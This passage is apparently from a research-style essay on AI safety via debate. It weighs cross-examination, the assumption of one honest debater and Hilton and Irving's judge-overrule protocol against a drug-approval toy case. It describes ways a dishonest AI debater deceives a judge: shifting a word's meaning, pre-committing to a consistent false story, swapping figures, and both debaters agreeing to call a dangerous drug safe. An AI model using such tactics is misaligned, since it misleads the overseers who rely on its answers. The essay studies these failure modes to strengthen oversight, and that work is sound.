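The cross-examination that fixed the meaning of "between" in the prime-counting debate can also deal with less tidy arguments. In one of the physics puzzles that Barnes and colleagues used, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. "Its displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, which it doesn't. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step was under attack.

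The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. This copy doesn't know which step the honest debater has since attacked, so it can't choose the meaning that would defend that step. If it commits to one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In an idealised setting, this extends the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is larger.

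Now suppose that the trial did find extra strokes, and A asks copies of B how many patients in each group had strokes, which page the figures are on, and which hospital had the most cases. If B makes up each answer on the spot from 20 equally likely options, two copies will agree on any one answer one time in 20 and on all three one time in 8,000. Truthful copies agree because they have read the same report.

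B can avoid this by settling on a false account before the copying, so that every copy remembers it. Even without preparation, copies of one model might follow the same simple rule, such as swapping the two groups' stroke figures and leaving everything else unchanged. This story is as consistent as the truth, because nearly all of it is true. Barnes and colleagues expect the honest debater to win by attacking the flaw once the liar has committed to a story, but here the flaw is a pair of numbers that the committee can't check.

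So the benefit depends on how carefully the liar has prepared. If cross-examination exposes half of B's lies and the committee otherwise follows its prior, the committee will be right 95% of the time. Its accuracy will fall back to 90% once debaters learn in training to tell one falsehood that every copy can repeat.

Cross-examination can also make an honest debater look like a liar. The rules let a debater put the same question to about ten copies of its opponent and show the judge whichever answer it prefers. If each copy of an honest debater makes a mistake 5% of the time, at least one of ten copies will make one about 40% of the time.

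*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) analyses a similar danger in court. In its model, nobody can lie outright, but witnesses may hold back evidence, and the cross-examiner chooses questions that make witnesses look as bad as possible. Suppose that 30 of 100 witnesses are hiding something decisive. A court that believes all 100 would make 30 mistakes. A harsh cross-examination might discredit 25 of the 30, along with nearly 25 honest witnesses. The court would still make about 30 mistakes, but most of them would now favour the cross-examiner.

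Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination alone shifts errors in this way without reducing them, and that it discourages the parties from gathering evidence. Given the same evidence, the court makes fewer errors if the witness's own side can question the witness again afterwards. In a debate, the honest debater could similarly show the judge the nine good answers.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

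Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, which also makes judging simpler. A debater caught in a lie should lose, and the judge doesn't have to weigh the rest of the arguments. They argue that the assumption can produce the right incentives even if it is false. If a judge who makes it prefers honesty to any dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy.

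When A and B contradict each other about strokes, the committee can't use the assumption to determine which of them is honest. The assumption helps only if the liar makes a mistake about something else, so the liar's best response is to tell the truth about everything except strokes.

The assumption can also do harm if debaters choose their own answers, because it implies that the judge should believe anything both debaters accept. If both find it less risky to call a dangerous drug safe, the committee will become certain that it is safe.

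Barnes and colleagues worried instead that a judge who rewards only complete honesty may not reward a debater for lying less, which could make it hard to train debaters to be honest at all. A reader replied that when both debaters lie, the judge will tend to catch the more blatant liar first, so lying less would still be rewarded.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Hilton and Irving's 2025 protocol for UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, deals with the judge's mistakes instead of the debaters' lies. It assumes that the judge answers at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, written ε (epsilon), but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. The debate has three steps:

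1. Bob chooses the questions on which he wants to overrule the judge.
2. A random sample of questions confirms that he has chosen no more than a fraction ε of them.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual, but whenever the judge answers one of the questions Bob chose, he can replace the answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of that many errors. Bob's choice of where to overrule the judge may cover far too many questions to list, so the protocol uses a copy of him called Cliff, made after Bob has seen the statement but before the debate. Cliff says whether Bob would overrule the judge on a given question. The protocol resets him after each answer so that he can't adapt to the debate. Hilton and Irving note that Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance, and they don't know how to avoid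 this.

The committee answers "no stroke" for all 1,024 sealed patient files and is wrong about the 31 that record one. Suppose the protocol lets Bob overrule it on 5% of the files, or 51. If Alice claims that there were no strokes, Bob changes the answers for those 31 files and wins, although the committee would have believed Alice. The strongest claim she can defend is that at most 51 files record a stroke, which is true.

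But this only repeats what the committee assumed at the start. Because it always answers "no stroke", it is wrong about exactly the files that record a stroke. Assuming that it is wrong about at most 5% of the files therefore means assuming that at most 51 record a stroke. It still can't tell whether the files record the 31 strokes it would expect anyway, or 50 because the drug is dangerous.

The protocol is more useful when the judge's answers contain some information. Suppose Alice needs a majority of 100 answers and Bob can change five of them. If 70 answers favor Alice, Bob can only reduce this to 65, so she wins. If 53 favor her, Bob can reduce this to 48 and win. The protocol therefore rejects conclusions that a few mistakes could overturn.

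The original dispute depends on the committee's answer to one question, whether the report contains a finding of extra strokes. This is a tiny fraction of all the questions people might ask the committee, so Bob can always overrule the answer. If Alice defends the drug, Bob changes the committee's "no" to "yes" and wins, whatever the trial found. If she attacks the drug, the committee's "no" already defeats her. In practice, whoever plays Alice has a burden of proof that nobody could meet.

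A reader of the UK AISI post raised this objection using an even better-informed judge who always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. Bob could still overrule every answer relevant to the program under debate, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs.

### Ordinary questions and those that debaters choose

The protocol also depends on whether ε refers to the questions people normally answer or to those that reach the judge after debaters have learned to play well. The UK AISI post warns that these could be very different. Trained debaters may lead the judge to strange questions that people rarely face and often get wrong.

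Suppose a judge is wrong about 2% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters have learned which subjects confuse people. Alice makes an argument that depends on 1,000 answers about those subjects, and the judge gets 150 of them wrong. If Bob may overrule the judge on 2% of debate questions, he can correct only 20 of the 150 mistakes, and Alice may win with a false claim. If he may overrule the judge on 2% of ordinary questions, he may be able to change all 1,000 answers, because people seldom ask about these subjects. Alice then can't prove her claim, whether it is true or false.

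Researchers can watch trained debaters to find out which questions the debates reach, but they may not know which questions count as ordinary. In both cases, they are still assuming the judge's error rate.

Another reader asked how an experiment could establish ε when nobody knows the right answers. Someone replied that larger or more expert teams could spend longer on some of the questions. They also suggested raising ε until the system stops doing useful work and then lowering it slightly, which bases the choice on usefulness instead of safety. Neither method would show how often the committee is wrong about sealed reports, because a larger team couldn't read them either.

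### How the rules change the errors

This table applies each rule to the same hundred drugs, ten of which are dangerous. It assumes that nobody can check what the reports contain, and that a claim counts as false if Alice fails to prove it.

| Rule | Dangerous drugs rejected | Safe drugs accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A must prove the danger | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90 |
| B must prove safety | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 |
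| Abstain if nobody can settle it | No decision | No decision | 0, with none wrong |
| Cross-examination exposes half of B's lies | 5 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 95 |
| Cross-examination of a well-prepared liar | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90 |
| Bob may overrule, Alice attacks the drug | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90 |
| Bob may overrule, Alice defends the drug | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 |

Of these rules, only cross-examination gets more decisions right than deciding by the prior, and only while liars are careless. A burden of proof stops a debater from winning by inventing a danger, but it also lets the opponent win by denying a real one. Abstaining removes right decisions along with wrong ones. Letting Bob overrule the judge prevents Alice from winning through a few of the judge's mistakes, but it also defeats true claims that depend on a few answers.

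The committee could combine cross-examination with Bob's power to overrule. Cross-examination is good at exposing elaborate lies. Bob can use his power to defeat a case that depends on a single false answer, but he can just as easily defeat an honest Alice whose whole case is one surprising finding in a sealed report.
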